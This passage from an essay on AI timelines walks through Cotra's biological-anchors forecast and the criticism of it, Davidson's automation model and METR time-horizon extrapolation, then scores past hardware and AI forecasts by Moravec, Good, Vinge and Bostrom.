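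Other evidence supports this. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that three improvements that work at any size cut the compute needed for a small model by a factor of 3.5, compared with 10 to 50 for the transformer at large scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed to offer little in 2019 tests on small models but became important once models grew. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that this began to work for language models once they were already good enough to earn some reward.

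### Why the two are hard to separate

Josephson calls hardware and algorithms complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. DeepSeek-V3 is his example of what good methods can do with limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But the methods that helped DeepSeek most are most effective in large models. Similarly, Patel and Han point out that much design work went into keeping large training runs from failing. That work may have saved little computation at a given size, but it let developers use more computation.

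It can also be ambiguous whether a gain comes from hardware or from better methods. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. When it buys more chips, communication between them becomes harder and the figure drops to 40%, until engineers write better software and restore it to 60%. The engineers can claim a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% of peak speed would count that improvement twice by adding it.

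Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, also tries to estimate what caused one real saving. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. A program called nanochat can now train a model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, better use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, and other combinations would fit as well.

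The nanochat run also offers a rough test of McCarthy's claim. It used eight H100 chips for three hours, or at most about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A PDP-10 doing a million operations a second would need almost three million years to do as much, and the resulting model is far below human level. No known way of training such a model would have worked on the machines that McCarthy thought sufficient. McCarthy could still be right, because he held that heavy use of computation shows only that programmers don't yet understand the task. But nobody has found the efficient program he had in mind, and developers made progress by using more computation.

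Forecasters who count training computation, such as Ajeya Cotra, have to assume a rate of algorithmic progress, and the choice is risky because that progress is linked to scale. If budgets stopped growing, computation would increase only with price-performance, by 49% a year. If methods also improved threefold a year whatever the budget, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year and close a thousandfold gap in under five years. But if the measured progress came entirely from using existing methods at larger scale, today's models already have the benefit, and closing the same gap would take 17 years. The 17-year figure is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI notes that models recently improved over a year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

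## Forecasts from the computation needed for training

In 2020, $1 million already bought ten times the computing rate that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain, yet nobody had built human-level AI. The crossing formula covers only the cost of running a mind. Developers also have to create one, and they create modern AI by training it, which takes far more computation than running it. Meta used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train LLaMa-3.1-405B, as much as the finished model would use to write almost 50 trillion tokens.

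Forecasters therefore began to ask when a developer could afford the total FLOP needed for a training run. McCarthy had said that fast hardware was no use until people knew how to program it. This approach partly addresses his objection, because training uses hardware to find the program. The forecaster still has to assume that known training methods would work if somebody spent enough on them.

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She had in mind a single trained model that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, at about 30% a year instead of 3%. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with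 the methods of 2020, and then when that much would become affordable. For the first estimate she used six biological anchors, quantities taken from biology that might resemble the amount required.

### One human lifetime

The simplest anchor is the computation that one brain performs while growing up. Cotra took the brain's rate as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to become a highly productive adult:

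10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This was only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra thought it far too low because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people do, so she multiplied it by 1,000, a factor she described as somewhat arbitrary. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language that a model has to learn from scratch.

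Cotra then lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford. She reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP had been enough, some company would have trained a transformative model and made a fortune. She ruled out anything below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar and reduced the probability of amounts between that and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Her scepticism about the unadjusted figure of 10²⁴ FLOP was justified, since LLaMa-3.1-405B used about forty times as much and was not transformative.

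### Training a network the size of a brain

Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three anchors that start from the brain's computing rate and work out how much experience a network of that size would need. They share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the rate at which the model computes when it runs at human speed. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. K × P^0.8 is the number of training examples, which grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. She based that relationship largely on experiments with language models.

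H, the effective horizon, is the amount of experience in one example. Epoch AI describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. Feedback on a next-word prediction arrives almost at once, while feedback on decisions about running a company might take years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered short, medium and long horizons, with middle values of about half a minute, nine hours and one year. The resulting median estimates of training computation are 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

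Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how quickly people learn new skills. Evolution produced that ability by selecting among animals that lived for months or years, so it might take as long to tell which of two models learns better. But developers can shorten the wait by rewarding behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and string them together. Cotra judged the medium horizon most likely.

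One of her examples applies the formula to a smaller problem, a model that masters unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She assumed that it would need an hour per example and a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size:

3,600 seconds × 10¹¹ FLOP/s × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, the training would have cost $200 million. That could explain why nobody had done it, since such a model would not have been worth the money.

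The genome anchor uses the same formula but takes the parameter count from the human genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. The idea is that evolution searched for compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might search in the same way. With horizons of 1 to 32 years, the median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra doubted this anchor, partly because of the video-game example. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so if genome size determined the cost, training the game-playing model would have taken one example per byte and cost under $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn this way.

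### All of evolution

The largest anchor is the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons appeared, some 600 million years ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was a tiny worm whose neurons performed 10,000 FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra gave a 90% chance that this amount of computation or less would be enough. By her figures, AlphaStar's training run used about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons. Evolution was also a wasteful search, because population sizes depended on the food supply and survival partly on luck.

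The table gives each anchor's median and weight, together with her assumptions about how far better methods would reduce the requirement.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Greatest reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000 times |
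| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000 times |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000 times |
| None of these is enough | Above all the anchors | 10% | Not modelled | Not modelled |

### From the requirement to 2052

Cotra used two more trends to turn the requirement into a date. She assumed that the number of FLOP a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

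The medium-horizon anchor shows how the pieces fit together. By 2045, ten doublings would have raised the computation per dollar from 10¹⁷ to about 10²⁰ FLOP. Spending would have reached its ceiling, which by then would be roughly $400 billion, so the largest run could use

10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × (4 × 10¹¹) dollars = 4 × 10³¹ FLOP

Improvements in methods would also have reached their limit, cutting the requirement a thousandfold, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. This anchor's median requirement therefore becomes affordable in about 2045.

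Cotra's program did this for every year and for the whole range of probabilities around each anchor. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the report, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She thought the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

These are estimates of when the computation would become affordable. Cotra expected that the data and training tasks might not be ready by then, which would delay transformative AI, and that someone might find a cheaper way to build it, which would bring it forward. She guessed that the two effects roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050.

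### Whether brains say anything about machines

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that machines and brains use resources so differently that knowing how much one uses is little help in estimating how much the other needs. For example, nobody would predict human-level AI from the date when engineers could supply a computer with the 20 watts a brain uses. He also expected researchers to invent new methods, whose computing needs nobody could calculate from the methods of 2020.

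Yudkowsky also complained that such forecasts always put human-level AI about thirty years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years away. Alexander's 2022 review includes an imagined exchange between the two sides, in which the reply is that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if used in earlier years. That would mean the forecast date has not been receding. But the reply is weaker than it sounds, because a forecaster in 1990 had no experiments with large language models from which to estimate the number of training examples.

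Much of the argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay was about whether computation deserved so much attention. Carl Shulman replied that over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so hardware explained more of the progress. Vanessa Kosoy answered that even a constant number of researchers keeps producing new methods, and doubted that a chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3, however much computing power it had.

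Paul Christiano offered evidence from chess that partly supports both. With modern programs, somebody could have won the 1995 computer chess championship while spending about a fiftieth as much on computing as the winner did. With modern hardware and the old programs, they could have spent well under a thousandth as much. But when he took the standard of play in 2015 as the target, software mattered far more, because extra computing power barely helped the old programs reach it. The relative importance of hardware and software therefore depends on the target, and no program has reached the target of human-level AI.

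Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had found, but defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If the anchors mainly limit how late the date could be, a new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected would bring AI sooner without discrediting them. This defence makes the anchors much less useful as a forecast, because a limit on how late AI could arrive doesn't show whether to expect it in 2030 or 2050.

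Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, revisited the dispute after five years of progress. He found that no new method had overturned the framework, and that AI had mostly improved through more computation, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050 because, if existing methods took that long, researchers would find better ones first. Alexander thought this argument was basically right, although existing methods had advanced faster than either Cotra's or Yudkowsky's argument required.

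### A date that rests on a few inputs

According to Alexander, the blogger Nostalgebraist made the narrower criticism that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since if chips keep getting cheaper for enough decades, even the computation in the evolution anchor becomes affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that the model is still useful because it calculates a date from them.

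The calculation for the medium-horizon anchor helps to decide between them. In 2020, a few million dollars bought about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Higher spending closes five of the eleven, better methods three and cheaper computing the other three, so Moore's law accounts for only about a quarter of the total. Nostalgebraist's argument is stronger for the larger anchors, because after 2045 spending and better methods have both nearly reached their limits and further progress depends almost entirely on the price of computing. The long-horizon anchor, reduced to 10³⁴ FLOP, would take until about 2063 to reach.

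Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on little evidence. Cotra herself had written that she spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years because she reasoned that researchers could work directly on reducing the computation needed for a well-defined benchmark, but not for a transformative model that didn't yet exist.

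Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident. The model used a range of possible values for the computation required, but single fixed values for the price trend and algorithmic progress. Cotra had published a spreadsheet in which readers could change these values, and had tried some alternatives herself. But Alexander notes that she still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones that forecasters were typically naming in 2026.

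Hobbhahn's remedy would have helped only partly. A range of values centred on slow algorithmic progress would have made early dates more probable but left the median about the same. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, also guessed that progress would be faster than she assumed, and that correction matters more.

The forecast depends heavily on the inputs chosen. In the discussion of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised the framework and wrote that everybody's forecasts should be variations on it. He later recalled that he had replaced the spreadsheet values he disagreed with and ended up with a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050, he did not admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. The critic's main point still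 holds, because the framework does not by itself favour either date.

### What the data showed

Alexander's 2026 review compares the assumptions with what happened between 2020 and 2025, using a report card by John Crox that draws on Epoch AI's data. Cotra's model and its 2023 successor implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, which matches the forecast for effective compute only by coincidence, and algorithmic progress contributed a further factor of 3, compared with about 1.3 in the models.

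Alexander estimates that training human-level AI would take about twelve orders of magnitude more computation than training GPT-3, which is close to the medium-horizon anchor. At a constant annual growth factor g, the wait is 12 / log₁₀(g) years. The table gives the wait for the assumed rates, for the measured rates, and with only one of the two inputs corrected. The assumed rate for physical computation is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

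| Case | Physical computation, per year | Algorithmic progress, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Physical computation corrected | 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 2.8 times | 3 times | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 times | 3 times | 10.7 times | 12 |

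Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's decision to lower the rate explains less than a third of that share. The unadjusted halving time of 16 months still implies progress by a factor of only 1.7 a year, so most of this part of the error came from using image classifiers as a guide to language models. Alexander adds that measured progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and faster on hard ones.

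The corrected figure is also uncertain. It agrees with the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but part of the gain they measured may depend on budgets continuing to grow.

The choice of anchor affects the forecast much less than these rates do. A tenfold change in the training requirement shifts the date by 1.8 years at the assumed growth rate and by about one year at the measured rate. Alexander found that removing every anchor except the medium horizon hardly changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. This is reassuring about the final date but less so about the biological reasoning, since a forecaster who had guessed 10³⁵ FLOP would have reached almost the same date.

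Six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year cover just over six of the twelve orders of magnitude, so AI would be about halfway there by 2026. The rest would take until 2032 at the same pace. If budgets stopped growing in 2026, growth would slow to about 4.5-fold a year and the rest would take until about 2035. Both dates assume that the requirement of twelve orders of magnitude is right, which the measurements since 2020 have not tested.

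Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.

### Letting AI speed up the research

In Cotra's model, algorithmic progress happens at a fixed rate, whoever does the research. Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in his 2023 model. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, he kept using biological anchors to estimate the computation needed for training, but divided the work of improving hardware and software into many tasks, which AI takes over one by one as effective compute grows. Epoch AI's GATE model takes the same approach.

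Davidson's central estimate was that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of the early 2020s. A system able to do 20% of tasks would need 10³² FLOP, and one able to do 1% would need 10³⁰. Each task that AI takes over frees researchers to work on the others, so progress speeds up between 1% and full automation.

How much it speeds up depends on the returns to research. In the model, each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, whose work produces another 1.25 doublings. Each round yields more than the last, so growth accelerates until it meets some limit. But the 1.25 figure is rather uncertain, and if returns were below 1, each round would yield less and the process would fade.

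According to Alexander, the change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's best guess was a 30% chance that the world would go from 20% to full automation of cognitive work in under three years, and a 70% chance that it would take less than ten.

Crox updated the model in February 2025. The version he started from has full automation arriving in about 2040, and he made two changes.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
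|---|---|
| Original settings | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox then considered scenarios with slower growth in spending and different assumptions about the computation needed for training. The resulting forecasts ranged from 2026 to 2035 and averaged 2030.

Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone give a date of late 2034. The lower training requirement changed the date more. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though anything from 1% to 10% seemed reasonable to Crox, and rated those systems at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson's spacing between 1% and 100% automation then puts full automation at 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below the original figure. This replaces a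 guess based on brains with one based on what present systems can do.

Crox gave the model's original growth in effective compute as 2.5-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold in Alexander's review. The lower figure follows from the model's default settings, in which the world economy grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing 19%, the share of that computing used for training 55%, and software efficiency about 25%:

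1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55 × 1.25 ≈ 2.4

Very slow improvement in hardware brings this to about 2.5. Alexander counts the falling price of computation separately, and multiplying 2.4 by a typical yearly gain in price-performance of 1.49 gives about 3.6. The two baselines therefore probably differ mainly in how much they allow for cheaper hardware.

The lower baseline fits Cotra's forecast better over the long run. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 together imply growth of 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year for most of the anchors. At 2.5-fold a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, from 2020 to 2050, which is close to her median. At 3.6-fold a year, it would take until 2042.

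### Extrapolating performance instead

Since 2025 some forecasters have stopped estimating the required computation from biology and have instead extrapolated from measurements of what AI systems can do. The measurement they use most is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019.

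The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, bases its models on this trend. The forecaster picks the time horizon at which AI could do the work of a software developer or researcher, and calculates when the trend will reach it. The formula has the same shape as the one for hardware:

t = D × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

Alexander reports the group's guess that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to start seriously improving itself. If the present horizon is one working day of 8 hours and doubles every six months, a horizon of three working weeks (120 hours) is about four doublings, or two years, away. A horizon of three working months (about 500 hours) is six doublings, or three years, away. Choosing the longer requirement therefore delays the forecast by one year. By contrast, Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders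 of magnitude apart, or about 23 years at her assumed rate of growth.

The method is more precise, but it assumes that the test measures the right thing. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable results. A three-month research project has vaguer goals and depends on other people, so a model with a measured horizon of three months might still be unable to run one. Alexander, who has worked with the group, accepts that the horizon needed in practice might look quite different on METR's graph. Forecasters still have to guess the required horizon, as Cotra had to guess the training requirement.

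The shape of the curve matters even more. In the first version of its model, from early 2025, the group put a 45% chance on growth faster than exponential, before counting any help from AI in the research. If the first doubling takes six months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the waits add up to

6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

An unlimited number of doublings then fits into five years, so the curve reaches any horizon, however long, within that time. The forecast date hardly depends on the required horizon. It depends mainly on the 10% figure, which nobody can measure from a few years of data. Kurzweil's accelerating curve for hardware had the same weakness.

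A performance trend also does not show what causes it. The anchor models let a forecaster ask what happens if spending levels off or chips stop improving, whereas extrapolating test results assumes the trend will continue. The group's December 2025 model addresses this by bringing back effective compute and the automation of research. It uses the time horizon to set the requirement that Cotra had taken from biology.

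Hardware may still matter a great deal, according to a model by Whitfill and colleagues in which spending on computation also drives algorithmic progress. Both the time horizon and training computation grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and in the model their growth rates have to be proportional. If budgets stopped rising and training computation grew only 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, its growth on a logarithmic scale would fall to a quarter of its earlier rate. A horizon that had been doubling every six months would then take two years to double, and six doublings would take twelve years instead of three. This result assumes that software progress cannot feed on itself, as it can in Davidson's model.

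## How past forecasts turned out

A forecast based on hardware trends usually gives two dates, one for brain-equivalent hardware and one for human-level AI. As of December 2026, several of the hardware dates had proved right. The early dates for human-level AI had all proved wrong, but most of the dates forecasters had given for it since the mid-1980s were still in the future.

### AI in December 2026

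Whether the forecasts of intelligence were right depends partly on whether human-level AI already exists. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, at a 50% success rate, on new, harder tasks, mostly in software. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, so it doubled roughly every four months.

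In the same month, Epoch AI tested six recent models on work its own staff do, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

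The two results are compatible, because METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, while much of Epoch AI's work depends on judgement. Together they suggest that AI could not yet do all the intellectual work humans do, although it already did some of that work better than most people. Forecasters still disagreed about when it would be able to do all of it. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

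### Moravec's hardware dates

Moravec revised his forecast several times over 35 years, changing the budget and the brain estimate as well as the date. He later recalled that in 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for this. He then expected a supercomputer with enough power in about twenty years, if people worked as hard on it as the weapons laboratories did on theirs.

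Between those two forecasts, Moravec (1976) made a bolder one in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He predicted that within ten years a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million small computers, up from a thousand. He expected the mass market for microprocessors to cut the cost of computing a hundredfold in five years, as had happened with pocket calculators, and the usual trend to cut it another tenfold in the next five.

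The table compares Moravec's forecasts with what happened. The last three outcomes use AI chip prices and treat one of his operations as one FLOP.

| Forecast made | Budget or machine | Operations per second | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A few billion dollars | 10¹² | About 1984 | Nobody tried |
| 1976 | $1 million | 10¹² | About 1986 | About 2000 |
| Late 1970s | Supercomputer | 10¹² | About 2000 | 1996 |
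| 1988 | $10 million supercomputer | 10¹³ | Before 2010 | By 2004 |
| 1988 | $1,000 personal computer | 10¹³ | By 2030 | About 2020 |
| 1998 | $1,000 computer | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | About 2026 |
| 2009 | Home computer | 10¹⁴ | 2029 to 2039 | About 2026 |

The 1976 forecast failed because Moravec expected a thousandfold improvement in a decade when progress was unusually slow. Nordhaus later measured a doubling time of 3.2 years for 1975 to 1985, which gives only a ninefold improvement in ten years. Moravec's 1999 prices suggest that the target was met soon after 1999. An Apple iBook then cost $1,600 and executed 500 million instructions per second, so a million dollars' worth of them would have executed about 3 × 10¹¹ per second, a third of what he had forecast for the mid-1980s.

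Moravec's forecasts for supercomputers did much better. ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, passed 10¹² FLOP/s in 1996. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. His 1988 forecast that a $10 million machine would reach this speed therefore came true about six years early.

The forecasts for $1,000 machines also look accurate, but only on AI chips. Moravec's 1998 paper predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s, and at the end of 2025 chips that performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost about $1,100. However, Moravec's chart followed general-purpose computers, which have improved far more slowly. He put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS in 2009, so it needed 13 more doublings to reach 100 million MIPS. At the rates Coyle and Hampton measured for ordinary processors, its speed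 would have doubled only two or three times by 2022. The forecast came true because designers of graphics chips found a faster way to do arithmetic in parallel.

In 2009, Moravec wrote that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which means 2029 to 2039. Grace noted in 2015 that he seemed to have lengthened his forecast, since in 1998 he had predicted the 2020s. But Moravec had already given a forecast with the same dates in 1999, when he wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that it would take 30 or 40 years. He also reported there that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, a pace that would have closed a millionfold gap in 20 years. By allowing 30 or 40, he assumed that each doubling would take a year and a half to two years.

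### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with partly invented speakers, Yudkowsky has Moravec predict in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". The character reasons that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers will match that speed by about 2010, so intelligence should follow immediately.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to match human intelligence within forty years, or by 2028, around the time he thought a personal computer would have enough power. The book's date of 2010 refers to a $10 million supercomputer with that much power, not to human-level intelligence. He also described a robot of "half a century" later that would reason far better than people but see and move about only as well as they do.

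Moravec later recalled that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so he worked out when the hardware would be cheap instead of using the supercomputer date. In 1998 he still thought supercomputers were too valuable to use for AI. The dialogue treats a date for the hardware as a date for AI, a step Moravec had considered and rejected.

Yudkowsky also gives the hardware forecast too little credit. According to a footnote to the dialogue, Moravec "just about nailed" the supercomputer date, and the actual year was 2008, four years after the Virginia Tech machine.

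The dialogue's portrayal would have fit the younger Moravec better. In 1976 he wrote of achieving human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", and he did derive that from the date when a million dollars would buy enough computing. That forecast was wrong about both hardware and intelligence. Yudkowsky's main objection is that forecasters can use computing power to predict a date for AI only if they know how much of it AI needs at a given level of knowledge, and this applies to 2028 as much as to 2010.

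### Moravec's dates for intelligence

Moravec's dates for human-level AI moved further than his dates for hardware. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, expected robots to surpass humanity in about fifty years, after four generations of roughly ten years each. Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, predicted human-level machines by 2040 and machines that surpass people by 2050. His date for human-level machines had slipped from 2028 to 2040 between 1988 and 1999, about as fast as time passed. It then seems to have stopped slipping, since in 2009 he still expected robots to surpass people well before 2050.

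None of these dates has arrived, but Moravec also predicted intermediate steps, and some of those can be scored.

| Generation of robot | Years, as given in 1994 | MIPS, as given in 1994 | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moving around and handling objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from reward and punishment |
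| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million | Primate | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30 million | Human | Reasoning |

By 1999 Moravec had raised his estimate of the computing power needed for the first generation of robots to 5,000 MIPS. He thought that by about 2010 these robots would be as big as people and able to do almost any simple chore, such as dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish. A home computer had twice that power by 2009, but nobody was selling such a robot. His earlier prediction in *Mind Children*, of a general-purpose home robot within ten years, had also failed.

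Moravec's 1999 forecast for a narrower job was more accurate. He expected that 1,000 MIPS would be enough to steer industrial vehicles through unfamiliar buildings, and that such machines were less than ten years away. By 2004 his company, Seegrid, was building vehicles that navigated by sight with about that much computing. Enough hardware had led to a useful machine for this limited job, but not for general household work.

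Machines learned to reason sooner than Moravec's scheme implied, and by a different route. He thought the quickest way to the hardest abilities was to build robots that see and move, and he estimated that the reasoning programs of 1994 covered about a millionth of the problem. Developers instead trained models on text, and by 2026 those models were proving theorems without a body. They do not fulfil his forecast for 2040, which was for a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual abilities.

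In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec also wrote that if his assumption about computing power was wrong, people would find skills that robots could not acquire even with enough power to match the whole brain. By his estimate of the brain's power, the largest data centre of November 2026 matched about 15 million brains, yet the best models still fell short on Epoch AI's tasks. This is evidence against a simple version of his view, in which ability follows quickly from hardware, but it does not show that machines cannot acquire the missing skills, which may need only better training.

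### Good and the early optimists

The mathematician I. J. Good revised his predicted dates at least as often as Moravec did. Muehlhauser (2016) traced them to the original publications in a review of the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy.

| Year | Good's forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972 to 1989 |
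| 1962 | An explosive development in science, led by machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the century | By 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. All four forecasts failed. The 1959 forecast was at least conditional on someone building the machine within a hundred years, which Good thought more likely than not.

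Good made an argument about cost but did not calculate when hardware would match the brain. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. He put the total at 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He gave no method for estimating how long it would take to build the lizard-level machine.

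Some other early forecasts have a worse reputation than they deserve. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found so many errors in the article, including Turing's first name given as "Ronald", that the denial is easy to believe. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical settings, some kinds of problem-solving and jobs that involve face-to-face contact.

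Simon made a more specific forecast in 1957, that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1977 McCarthy said that AI would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that the forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2477.

### Vinge and Bostrom

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computers but did not estimate the brain's computing rate. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence. The start of 2030, the last year in his wider range, is a little over three years away.

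In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom estimated that human-level intelligence would probably need 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If Moore's law held, he expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Both hardware forecasts were right. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2005, and Fugaku was well above 10¹⁷ by 2020. Bostrom also argued that superhuman AI would follow within the first third of the century. That forecast stays open until about 2033.

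### Kurzweil's two records

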